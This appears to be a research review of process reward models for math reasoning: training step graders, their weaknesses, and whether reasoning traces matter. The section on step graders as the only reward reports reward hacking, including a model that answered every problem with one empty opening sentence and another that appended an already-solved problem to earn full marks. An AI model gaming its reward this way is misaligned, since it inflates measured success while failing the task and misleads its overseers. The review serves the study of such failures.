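*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, trains a step grader without using step labels. In its method, TIPS, the grader writes out its reasoning, labels each step of a solution as right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, whatever it wrote about the steps. Training used only 3,200 solutions.

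A 4-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues' larger grader, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on step labels, scores 78.3. The improvement depended on written reasoning. In a test with a similar model that doesn't normally write long traces, the step-judging score rose by 13.9 points when the grader reasoned first. When it output only the labels and the verdict, the score rose by 0.7 points and its verdicts got worse.

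The explanation is that finding the faulty step is often the best way to reach the right verdict. Checks that find it therefore tend to earn the reward, and training reinforces them. *Inducing Process Supervision* expresses this as a lower limit on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ H − E − U

H is the uncertainty about the verdict before the grader reasons, E is the uncertainty implied by its error rate afterward, and U is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew which steps were right. Suppose the grader starts with no idea whether a solution is right (H = 1 bit), is wrong 10% of the time after reasoning (E ≈ 0.47 bits), and the steps fully determine the verdict (U = 0). Its reasoning must then carry at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

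This doesn't guarantee that the grader can find the mistake. Learning only that a solution is wrong somewhere gives information about its steps, and that could be enough to satisfy the formula. Something like this may have happened to the one model whose verdicts improved while it got worse at locating errors. *Inducing Process Supervision* suggests that the model found a shortcut to the verdict. The models that kept improving already tended to work through solutions step by step.

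TIPS seems to contradict one of Khalifa and colleagues' results. When they selected written checks by the final verdict instead of the step labels, they got almost twice as many examples but a much worse grader. The difference may come from how the graders learned. ThinkPRM learned to imitate the selected checks, including any that reached the right verdict by misjudging steps. In TIPS, the grader tries many checks of its own and training makes the unsuccessful ones less likely, so careless checking that usually leads to wrong verdicts should gradually disappear. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has compared the two methods directly.

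Results from both methods suggest that a grader learns more from practising how to check a solution than from copying labels. However, TIPS helped only slightly with choosing answers. After this training, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model was 25 points better at locating errors, but its accuracy when picking the best of eight solutions rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

ProcessBench also contains only mathematics, where knowing which steps are right is usually enough to tell whether the answer is right. When judging software agents that search for information and use tools, three models improved at identifying the first mistake by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average. An agent can take only reasonable steps and still fail because it never looked something up. In that case, correctly judging that the agent failed teaches the grader little about the individual steps.

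## What models learn when a step grader is their only reward

A step grader that usually picks good solutions from an ordinary batch may still be a poor source of rewards, because training makes a model more likely to write whatever the grader scores highly, including text it scores highly by mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In *Reward Under Attack* (March 2026), Rishabh Tiwari and colleagues tested step graders for this weakness, first by altering finished solutions and then by training a model.

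### Altered solutions and altered questions

Tiwari and colleagues began with two 7-billion-parameter graders. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-PRM judges whether each step is correct, and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM predicts whether a solution will reach the right answer. Tiwari's team scored each solution by its lowest step score when using the first grader and by its last step score when using the second.

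They then used GPT-4o to make eight kinds of change to solutions from ProcessBench or to the questions. Four kinds kept the meaning, so a good grader's score should barely change. The other four should have changed the score. For example, one question's distance to work was changed from 3 miles to 8, while the solution still used 3. In another case, a baseless assumption that two numbers were both greater than 20 was added to the solution. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

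| Change | Qwen grader | Skywork grader |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Order changed within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

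The text of the paper doesn't match these figures. It describes Skywork as reliably penalising a swapped question, with most drops around 0.8, and Qwen as largely missing the swap. In the table, however, Qwen's average drop is larger. If Skywork's average drop really is 0.20, with the reported standard deviation of 0.25, no more than about 15% of its drops can be as large as 0.8. According to a figure caption, Qwen also misses false assumptions, although its average drop for them is 0.78. It is therefore unclear which grader misses which fault. Both the text and the table show that rewording hardly changes either grader's scores and that neither grader catches every serious fault.

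Some of the small drops may be reasonable. ProcessBench includes faulty solutions, whose scores were already too low to fall much. A forecasting grader like Skywork also need not lower its score for a false assumption that the later steps ignore, since the solution will still reach the same answer.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested how well graders choose solutions when part of their input is missing. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 64.4% across four problem sets with one attempt per problem. When a small Skywork grader chose among 16 attempts, the average rose to 66.5%. It was still 66.1% when the question was removed from the grader's input, so most of the gain didn't depend on the question. With the second half of each solution missing, the average was only 64.6%.

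This is understandable, because someone who reads "80 × 0.75 = 60; 60 × 1.10 = 66" can check the arithmetic and see that the lines connect without knowing that the problem is about a jacket. But they can't tell whether the problem asked for the price or the saving. The graders did respond to the question when they had one. When a grader chose among eight attempts by a weaker model, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 33.0%, but it fell to 23.2% when the question was swapped. An answer grader showed the same pattern, so the weakness isn't specific to step graders. Xu and colleagues conclude that graders check consistency without understanding the causal link between a question and its solution. The evidence supports the claim about consistency better than the claim about understanding, because a grader that does compare the question with the solution would be expected to respond to changed numbers.

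### Training on the grader's score alone

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems, using the grader's score as the only reward. One run used the Qwen grader, and the other used a Skywork grader with 1.5 billion parameters.

With the Skywork grader, the model learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Its average reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy on AIME stayed near zero and peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems set each year.

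With the Qwen grader, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training updates and accuracy fell to 0%. By then, the model responded to every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

That sentence contains no mistake, so a grader that only penalizes mistakes gives it full marks. A real attempt is much riskier. If each step that a weak model writes has a 70% chance of being sound, only about 3% of its ten-step solutions will have no faulty step. When a solution's score is the score of its worst step, nearly all of these attempts score lower than the empty opening.

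### How much of the gain was style

The Skywork run is harder to interpret because the model still wrote mathematics. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the grader was responding to the mathematics or to the way the model had learned to present it, using 2025 AIME problems that the model hadn't trained on. The untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average, and the trained model's scored 0.641. When they reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472.

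- total gain from training: 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395
- gain lost by rewording: 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169, or 43% of the total
- gain left after rewording: 0.472 − 0.246 = 0.226, or 57% of the total

Rewording should have left the gain almost intact if all of it had come from better mathematics. The lost 43% must have depended on phrasing that the grader scored higher.

The altered solutions had seemed to show that phrasing hardly affects these graders. But those solutions came from models that had never trained against the grader, whereas GRPO tries many phrasings and reinforces whichever score best. It can find a preference that ordinary rewording almost never touches. The graders also differed in size, and the smaller Skywork model may simply be easier to fool. (Strings of tokens chosen specifically to raise the score fooled it easily too.)

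The other 57% can't be assumed to reflect better reasoning, because rewording keeps the number of steps, their order, the choice of method and every calculation. A long wrong solution that has been reworded still sets out its variables, works through cases and ends with a boxed number. Near-zero accuracy gives no sign that the mathematics improved, but it doesn't rule out improvement, since a model could get more of the early steps right on an AIME problem and still miss the answer. People would have to check the steps from before and after training to settle this, and the paper reports no such check.

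### Why hard problems make a grader easier to exploit

The experiment trained a weak model on a small number of very hard problems. It also had no comparison run that rewarded correct answers, though that reward might also have taught the model little, since it almost never solves such problems. The result therefore shows that a grader's score can rise without accuracy improving, but not how often this happens with a stronger model or with more and easier problems.

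A formula in Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, suggests that conditions matter a great deal. Let p be the share of a model's solutions that are right and α the chance that the grader accepts a wrong one. If the grader accepts every right solution, then:

share of accepted solutions that are right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)α)

Suppose a grader accepts every correct solution and wrongly accepts one bad solution in ten. If a model solves 70% of its problems, 96% of its accepted solutions are right, and rewarding them is mostly harmless. If it solves only 3%, just 24% of its accepted solutions are right, so training mainly reinforces convincing mistakes. These figures describe a single round of selection. Over further training, the grader's error rate can rise as the model finds more ways to get bad solutions accepted.

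Models have exploited graders in other experiments too. In one test in *ScalePRM*, the model learned to attempt the problem and then append a different, already solved problem, which earned full marks from the graders. With step graders, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, and accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems dropped to near zero. A grader of whole solutions also failed, but not until about update 400. These runs lacked the usual rules that a response must contain exactly one answer and nothing after it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several studies in which models padded their solutions with correct but needless steps, or wrote hardly any steps, without getting more answers right.

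### Why DeepSeek gave up on step graders

DeepSeek tried step graders while developing its reasoning model R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three reasons for dropping them. First, it is hard to define a step outside well-structured mathematics. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may not be good enough and people can't label enough steps. Third, DeepSeek found that a learned grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the grader takes more computing power and complicates the process.

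DeepSeek instead used fixed rules to check the final answer and the response's format. R1-Zero, an early version trained this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. The company still thought step graders were good at ranking finished solutions, and cautioned that its failure to train with them doesn't mean they can't work in training. It published no figures from the failed attempts, so outsiders can't tell which grader or scoring rule caused the failure. Later in 2025, it returned to a learned grader for the proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2.

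### Counting only the worst step

"Inevitably" is probably too strong. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the trouble to how training turns step scores into credit. The standard method gives each step its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Their alternative gives the lowest score to every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one, and no credit to later steps. The example below uses invented scores to compare the two methods on a failed attempt at the jacket problem.

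| Line in the trace | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First find the reduced price, then add the tax." | +0.9 | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| "80 × 0.75 = 60" | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| "10% of 80 is 8, so the total is 68" | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

When the step scores are summed, the plan earns credit even though the solution fails, and the actual work loses credit. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, models trained this way learned to write the plan and leave out the solution. With the worst-step method, training on grader scores alone matched training on answers after about 30% as many updates. But some models still shrank their replies to one step or none, including the model trained on the Qwen grader's lowest score, so the method needs other safeguards. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the data reduced the hacking further and produced their best model.

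Gadetsky and colleagues used the worst-step method to compare two graders trained on the same solutions. One learned from step labels, and the other learned without labels, from a language model's probabilities for where each solution first went wrong. The problems were the harder ones from MATH, which the models could often solve.

Training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the labelled grader's scores collapsed in fewer than 50 updates. With the unlabelled grader, the same model finished training without any sign of exploiting the grader and scored 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% for a model rewarded for its answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 73.5% with the unlabelled grader and 70.0% with the answer reward. This smaller model reached 74.7% with the labelled grader before training collapsed, so a grader that eventually fails can still be useful if developers stop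 training in time. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model learned to exploit both graders.

Oddly, the unlabelled grader isn't especially good at finding errors. It scored between 40 and 58 on the four parts of ProcessBench, where Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter grader averages 73.5. A grader's skill at finding errors in other models' work evidently doesn't predict well how it will perform as a reward, and Gadetsky and colleagues haven't fully explained why. They also scored only the trained models' answers, so it's unclear whether the reasoning improved too.

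### Training graders on plausible mistakes

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues trace the problem to the grader's training data. In Lightman and colleagues' labels, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps. A grader that learns from one step at a time can therefore do well by accepting most steps. On the PRMBench test, the Qwen grader accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69.3% of wrong ones.

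Their method, PRISM, instead trains the grader on pairs, each containing a correct and a wrong next step for the same unfinished solution. If the grader gives these steps scores r⁺ and r⁻, training minimises −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This pushes the correct step's score above the wrong one's, most strongly when the wrong step scores higher. The existing labels yielded about 26,000 pairs. PRISM added many more by using a later step from the same solution as the wrong next step. In the jacket problem, "60 × 1.10 = 66" would count as wrong if it appeared before the solution had established the $60.

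The share of wrong steps accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. This is an improvement, but a grader that accepts nearly half of all wrong steps is still easy to exploit. The early steps may also hurt transfer because they train the grader to expect a certain order. It could then penalise a model that takes a shortcut and skips a line, though this was not tested.

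### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, keep the step grader unchanged but use its scores only when all of the model's attempts at a problem are wrong. If some attempts are right and some are wrong, only the answers determine the reward. If all are right, the model learns nothing from that problem.

Two attempts to find the coat's original price from the $99 total both fail. One correctly divides by 1.10 to get $90, but then adds 25% and ends at $112.50. The other takes 10% off and adds 25%, ending at $111.38. An answer reward would be the same for both. If a step grader gives the first attempt's steps 0.9 and 0.1, and the second's 0.1 and 0.1, VeriGate adds up the scores from each step onwards. This gives 1.0 and 0.1 for the first attempt and 0.2 and 0.1 for the second. It then normalises these four sums the way GRPO normalises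 rewards. The correct division gets +1.72, so training reinforces it, while the other three steps get between −0.40 and −0.66 and are discouraged.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The PRISM figures come from a separate paper, but its baseline scores are identical to those here, so the setups were probably the same.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
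|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71.11 | 39.80 | 15.10 | 7.35 | 15.29 |
| Product of the step scores | 31.16 | 14.20 | 3.61 | 6.25 | 5.04 |
| The same, with the PRISM grader | 42.53 | 15.80 | 9.64 | 5.88 | 4.00 |
| Step scores credited step by step | 67.70 | 34.00 | 7.23 | 7.35 | 10.37 |
| VeriGate | 72.10 | 41.60 | 27.71 | 9.93 | 15.50 |

A better grader recovered about 11 points on GSM8K, while crediting each step separately recovered more than 36 with the original grader. Each step's credit was a sum over later steps, but that kind of sum made training collapse in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Differences in the graders or in how the two methods normalise the credit might explain the different outcomes. Either way, a result for "step rewards" can depend heavily on how a method converts scores into credit.

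None of the three rewards based on step scores alone beat the answer reward on any of these sets. VeriGate beat it on all of them, although the advantage was small except on AMC. The average improvement of "about 20%" in the paper's abstract is relative to low starting scores and amounts to roughly three percentage points. A 7-billion-parameter model rewarded with the product of its step scores reached 92.00% on GSM8K, almost the same as the 92.33% it reached when rewarded for answers only. That fits the idea that stronger models are safer to train on a grader, but the larger model's training also adjusted far fewer parameters, which limits how much the model could change.

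VeriGate relies on the grader only for problems the model can't yet solve. Agrawal, Liu and Huang also trained models only on such problems, using 2,969 from MATH. The model rewarded for answers then scored 49.43% on GSM8K, and the one trained with VeriGate scored 68.01%. Accuracy on the hard problems themselves stayed close to zero under both rewards, even though the GSM8K difference looks like the benefit that the Lisp students got from their tutor. The paper doesn't report how the model performed before this training, so the step scores may have preserved what it could already do more than they taught it anything new.

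The paper also scored the trained models' solutions with a second grader that was not used in training, a check that would be useful in any experiment of this kind. The model trained on the product of the step scores averaged 0.508 with its own grader and 0.033 with the second one. VeriGate's model averaged 0.201 and 0.142, although both models got fewer than 2% of these answers right. The second grader's scores don't prove that any of the reasoning is sound, and two graders with similar training may miss the same errors. But when the two scores differ as much as 0.508 and 0.033, the model has probably learned what one grader rewards and little mathematics.

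## Models trained on correct, swapped and scrambled working

When a model learns little mathematics from a step grader, the grader's mistakes may be the cause. Several experiments rule this out by training small models to imitate worked solutions in which every step is correct. The models received no reward for their steps, so the results don't show directly what a step reward would do. But because a program can check every step of the training solutions and of the models' own traces, the experiments do show what a model can fail to learn from entirely correct steps.

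### Word problems that a program can check

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, introduced iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems modelled on GSM8K. It picks names at random, which makes the problems rather strange. Puduppully and colleagues use one with these facts:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea. (The ileum is part of the intestine.)
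- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. The marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea, which makes 39 organs per manatee. To keep numbers small, iGSM uses arithmetic modulo 23, which replaces every result with its remainder after division by 23. So 39 becomes 16, and 21 × 16 = 336 becomes 14, the answer.

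The hard part is working out which quantities depend on which. The problem doesn't include the number of organs a manatee has, so the model has to count ilea and salivary glands as organs and add them up. The walruses are irrelevant. The generator stores these relationships as a graph, with an arrow from each quantity to the ones calculated directly from it. A program uses this graph to apply the four checks for a valid trace.

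| A valid trace | A mistake in the salt marsh problem |
|---|---|
| Defines every quantity before using it | Using the number of salivary glands before working it out |
| Calculates each quantity from the right inputs | Adding the number of manatees to the 18 ilea |
| Gets the arithmetic right | 21 × 16 = 15 |
| Ends with the quantity asked for | Stopping at 16 organs per manatee |

The second check is too strict. In the problem, the number of manatees equals the number of salivary glands, so adding the manatees to the ilea is a sound shortcut, but the program rejects it. The checks also don't test how a step combines its inputs, so one trace passed even though the model had multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard. A step reward based on these checks would give that trace full marks.

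### Right answers with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on about 51 million problems, each with a valid trace and no unnecessary steps. The training problems took up to 15 operations, compared with five for the salt marsh problem. Even ignoring names and numbers, problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion different solution patterns, so a model this small can't memorise them. The test used 4,096 problems at each length.

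| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Right answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Share of those invalid traces that fail only when compared with the problem | 95.0% | 78.1% | 51.2% |

The last row covers traces that look fine to someone who hasn't read the problem. Nearly all of them use the wrong quantity in some step. Most of the other invalid traces contain notation errors, such as a capital U where the model had defined a lowercase u. None of the invalid traces that reached right answers failed because of an arithmetic mistake.

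A wrong quantity often did no harm because it happened to have the same value as the right one, or because the model later multiplied the result by zero. About 15% of answers in iGSM are zero, so mistakes probably do no harm more often than in ordinary arithmetic. Some of the same-value cases may be sound shortcuts like the one with the manatees. But even if every same-value case counted as valid, the share of right answers with an invalid trace would rise from under 0.2% at 15 operations to about 22% at 23.

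Validity was still a good predictor of a right answer. At 23 operations, 94% of valid traces gave the right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. By Wen and colleagues' argument, rewarding right answers would therefore tend to favour valid traces here. It would also reward the 750 invalid traces that gave right answers, whereas a reward based on the four checks would not.

Doubling the training hardly changed the results at 23 operations. Correct examples taught the model to write correct steps for problems of the length it was trained on, but more training at that length did not make its steps reliable on longer problems.

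### Asking a different question about the same problem

All the training problems asked for the last quantity in the graph, the one that nothing else depends on. A model could solve them either by working out what the question required or by always calculating towards the end of the graph. VanLehn's pupils faced the same ambiguity when they practised borrowing only on two-column problems, where the next column is always the leftmost one.

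To separate the two possibilities, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity, a test Ye and colleagues had devised. For example, if the salt marsh question asked for the number of salivary glands per manatee, the two organ totals would be unnecessary. Researchers also give altered problems to large models, but they rarely know exactly what those models were trained on.

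The model sometimes calculated quantities that only the old question needed. For problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct answers with at least one unnecessary quantity in the trace rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Quantities from the old question's calculation made up only 18% to 28% of the unnecessary quantities available, but 89% to 97% of those the model calculated. A merely careless model would have included quantities unrelated to the old question far more often.

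This looks like a practised routine that continues after the question has changed. But Puduppully and colleagues go too far in saying that minimality "fails" on this test, since more than 90% of right answers still came without unnecessary quantities. The model usually adapted to the new question and sometimes repeated the old calculation.

The extra steps can also be correct, in which case the trace passes all four checks. A step reward based on those checks would not discourage the habit.

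### The case that these models plan

Ye and colleagues argue that the models they trained on iGSM learned to reason. Their main evidence is that the models solved problems longer than any in training, wrote the shortest possible solutions, and had internal activations that contained something like a plan.

To look for a plan, Ye and colleagues froze a trained model, gave it a problem followed by the name of one quantity, and trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether the answer depended on that quantity. Before the model had written any of its solution, the classifier correctly labeled 99.8% of quantities in problems with 15 operations and 94.7% in problems with 23. The same method worked much worse on a model with random weights.

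Another classifier could identify which quantities depended on which, even for pairs irrelevant to a question the model had not yet read. Always guessing "no" would be right for 83% of pairs, but the classifier also detected about 98% or more of the real dependencies. The training solutions never listed these relationships, so the model can't have copied them.

The new experiments mainly weaken the argument based on short solutions. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on valid traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, whether or not it was needed. At 15 operations, only 40% of this model's traces were free of unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on the shortest solutions. Models evidently copy the style of solution they have seen. Because the question was always in the same position, it was also easy to mistake a routine for a plan.

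Puduppully and colleagues also had success on longer problems, but less than Ye and colleagues. Counting a solution only if all its steps were valid, Ye and colleagues reported 76.8% at 23 operations. Puduppully and colleagues followed the same recipe, but their model scored 39.7% by the same standard. Two of their own runs differed by ten points in the share of right answers, so chance may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

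Puduppully and colleagues examined only what the model wrote, so the evidence from activations still stands. There are signs that the model uses the information the classifier detects, although a classifier can also detect information that a model never uses. When the question changed and the model calculated an unnecessary quantity, the classifier had wrongly marked that quantity as necessary in 51% to 83% of cases, depending on the test. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model made these mistakes while planning. This is compatible with a practised routine, because a model can plan ahead and still tend to plan for the question it usually gets.

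### Mazes with someone else's working

If models learn from the meaning of correct steps, training them on irrelevant steps should make them perform much worse. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* using mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with a search trace followed by a path to the goal.

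The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore. It repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest sum of moves needed to reach it and estimated moves left to the goal, then adds that cell's open neighbours to the list. The trace records each cell that A* adds or picks, so a program can replay the search and find illegal actions.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained another set of models on swapped traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the search from an unrelated maze. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 mazes with traces in plain English. The table shows the percentage of test mazes for which each model found a path.

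| Model | Training mazes | Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | No loops | No loops | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| From scratch | No loops | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| From scratch | Scattered walls | Scattered walls | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| From scratch | Scattered walls | Caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Pretrained | No loops | No loops | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
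| Pretrained | No loops | No loops, long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Pretrained | No loops | Caves | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Pretrained | No loops | Scattered walls | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

Models trained from scratch on swapped traces did as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes far better, although none of the traces they wrote was valid. Models trained on a mixture of the two did worse than models trained on either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning.

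Valmeekam and colleagues consider the results for the pretrained model largely consistent with this, but their table suggests otherwise. That model did better with correct traces than with swapped ones on every kind of maze, and swapped traces gave it almost no advantage over paths alone. They acknowledge that it may have seen maze problems in its earlier training. Still, developers normally apply step rewards to pretrained models, so these results are more relevant than those for models trained from scratch.

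Correct traces also became less reliable on harder mazes, as they did on longer word problems. In a separate experiment, a model trained on 50,000 mazes solved 67.8% of new mazes that needed searches of a familiar length, and 88% of its successful paths came with a valid trace. It solved 16.2% of the mazes that needed the longest searches, and 52% of its successful paths there came with a valid trace.

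Valmeekam and colleagues then trained some of the models further with GRPO, rewarding only correct paths. The model that had learned from correct traces on mazes with scattered walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its successful paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. For the separate model trained and tested on mazes without loops, that share stayed between 97% and 98%. So Wen and colleagues' finding that answer rewards improve reasoning doesn't hold everywhere.

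### Right answers to questions with the wrong facts

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) makes a similar comparison with pretrained models that answer questions about a text. Each training trace gave a question type and facts for answering the question. One question asked where else a man worked while he was employed by a university from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace would give the type as "during" and include the fact that he worked for a museum from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace would give another type and an irrelevant fact, but the training answer would still be the museum.

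The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in three datasets. CoTemp QA covers events that overlap in time, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI contains short reasoning exercises.

| Collection | Model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
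| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on correct traces worked better than training on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, but clearly better than training without traces in only one. These traces probably help little because the model can often find the answer in the text without first writing down the type of question, whereas it has to calculate the number of organs in a salt marsh.

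Some of Bhambri and colleagues' other claims are less secure. They report in their abstract that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. In the text, they report that the smaller Llama model gave correct traces with wrong answers on 94.76% of MARCO samples, yet answered 33.7% of the questions correctly. The last two figures can't both be shares of all the questions, so it is unclear what the 28% measures. They also conclude from a statistical test that trace accuracy and answer accuracy are independent, but the test merely failed to find a link and covered only models trained on incorrect traces.

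### Whether a trace is a record of reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati co-authored the word-problem, maze and question-answering studies, so they are not entirely independent evidence. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, that a trace can help a model without leading logically to the answer. They think training may simply teach a model to add whatever text makes a right answer more likely, much as a user might find a helpful prompt.

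They accept that parts of a trace may correspond to reasoning, but they don't think readers can rely on this. They cite a study in which showing people a model's trace made them more likely to accept wrong answers. They would train models only for right answers, let the traces take any form, and check the answers separately. If they are right, rewarding steps that make sense to people could limit how well a model performs.

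*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) supports the opposite view. It examines how a large reasoning model plans to rearrange stacked blocks. The model's traces grew longer in proportion to the complexity of the plan, which the paper takes as a sign of step-by-step calculation. The model also did well when the same kind of problem appeared as an abstract graph with no mention of blocks, so it wasn't just recalling tricks for stacking.

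The length of a trace is weak evidence on its own. For Valmeekam and colleagues' model trained on mazes without loops, the rank correlation between trace length and the length of the true A* search was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on mazes with scattered walls. Good performance on the disguised problems is stronger evidence because it shows some transfer, but it doesn't show that the written steps produced the plan.

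Kambhampati and colleagues make a strong case that looking sensible is not a good reason to trust a trace. Their case doesn't show that the content of the training traces is unimportant, and the results on the word problems give good reason to think it can matter a great deal.

### Where correct steps made a difference

Puduppully and colleagues trained further models on traces from other iGSM problems, and on traces whose first sentences they had replaced with a block of the same tokens in random order. They trained another model to give the answer without any trace. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

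| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces could write about canned peas and chicken wings, then correctly answer a question about the bones of a shark. It scored 82%, but the irrelevant working didn't help, since the model that wrote no trace did better. Most of the problems in the first column are short, and both models could solve nearly all those with up to four operations. Both were close to guessing on problems longer than those in training.

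Scrambling the first 10% of sentences did not reduce performance, although it made every trace invalid. The scrambled block still contained the numbers, and the rest of the trace was readable. In one trace from the 30% version, the model took two correct values, 13 and 22, from the scrambled block and used them in later steps. It had evidently done some of the early calculations, even though it wrote them in a form that no person could follow. Scrambling more of the trace reduced performance severely, particularly on long problems.

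Swapped traces may have done better in mazes because the unfamiliar mazes differed in layout but not in size. Longer word problems require more calculations in sequence, as Puduppully and colleagues point out. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it writes each token, so it has to write out the intermediate results of a long calculation. This doesn't explain why unrelated traces raised a maze model's accuracy from 10% to 83%.

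The shortest traces may not have been the best preparation for longer problems. The model that learned to calculate every quantity scored only 86.5% at 15 operations, but it scored 68.7% at 23 operations and 67.0% in a second run. All three models trained on the shortest solutions scored below 59% at 23 operations. Calculating everything probably gave the model more practice with long chains. A step reward that penalises every unnecessary step could make traces tidier but reduce this practice.

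Training on correct steps helped the models solve longer problems. At 20 operations, five more than the training limit, the model trained on correct traces solved 83% of problems, while the model trained without traces solved 18%. The longer problems used the same kinds of relationship as the shorter ones, so this isn't far transfer. If step rewards have a similar effect, they should help most when a problem has too many steps for the model to solve without writing them down. The gains that Zhang, Neubig and Yue found on longer problems fit that expectation.

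## Testing models with altered problems, concept questions and counterexamples

The researchers who trained small models on word problems and mazes knew exactly what those models had practised. Outsiders don't know what large commercial models have practised, and companies rarely publish the rewards they used. But anyone can test a finished model the way psychologists test pupils. A failure may show that the model relies on a routine, but not which part of the training taught it.

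### New numbers, same method

The best-known early test of this kind, GSM-Symbolic (2024), changed only the names and numbers in existing problems. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 new versions of each. They reported lower scores on the new versions across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

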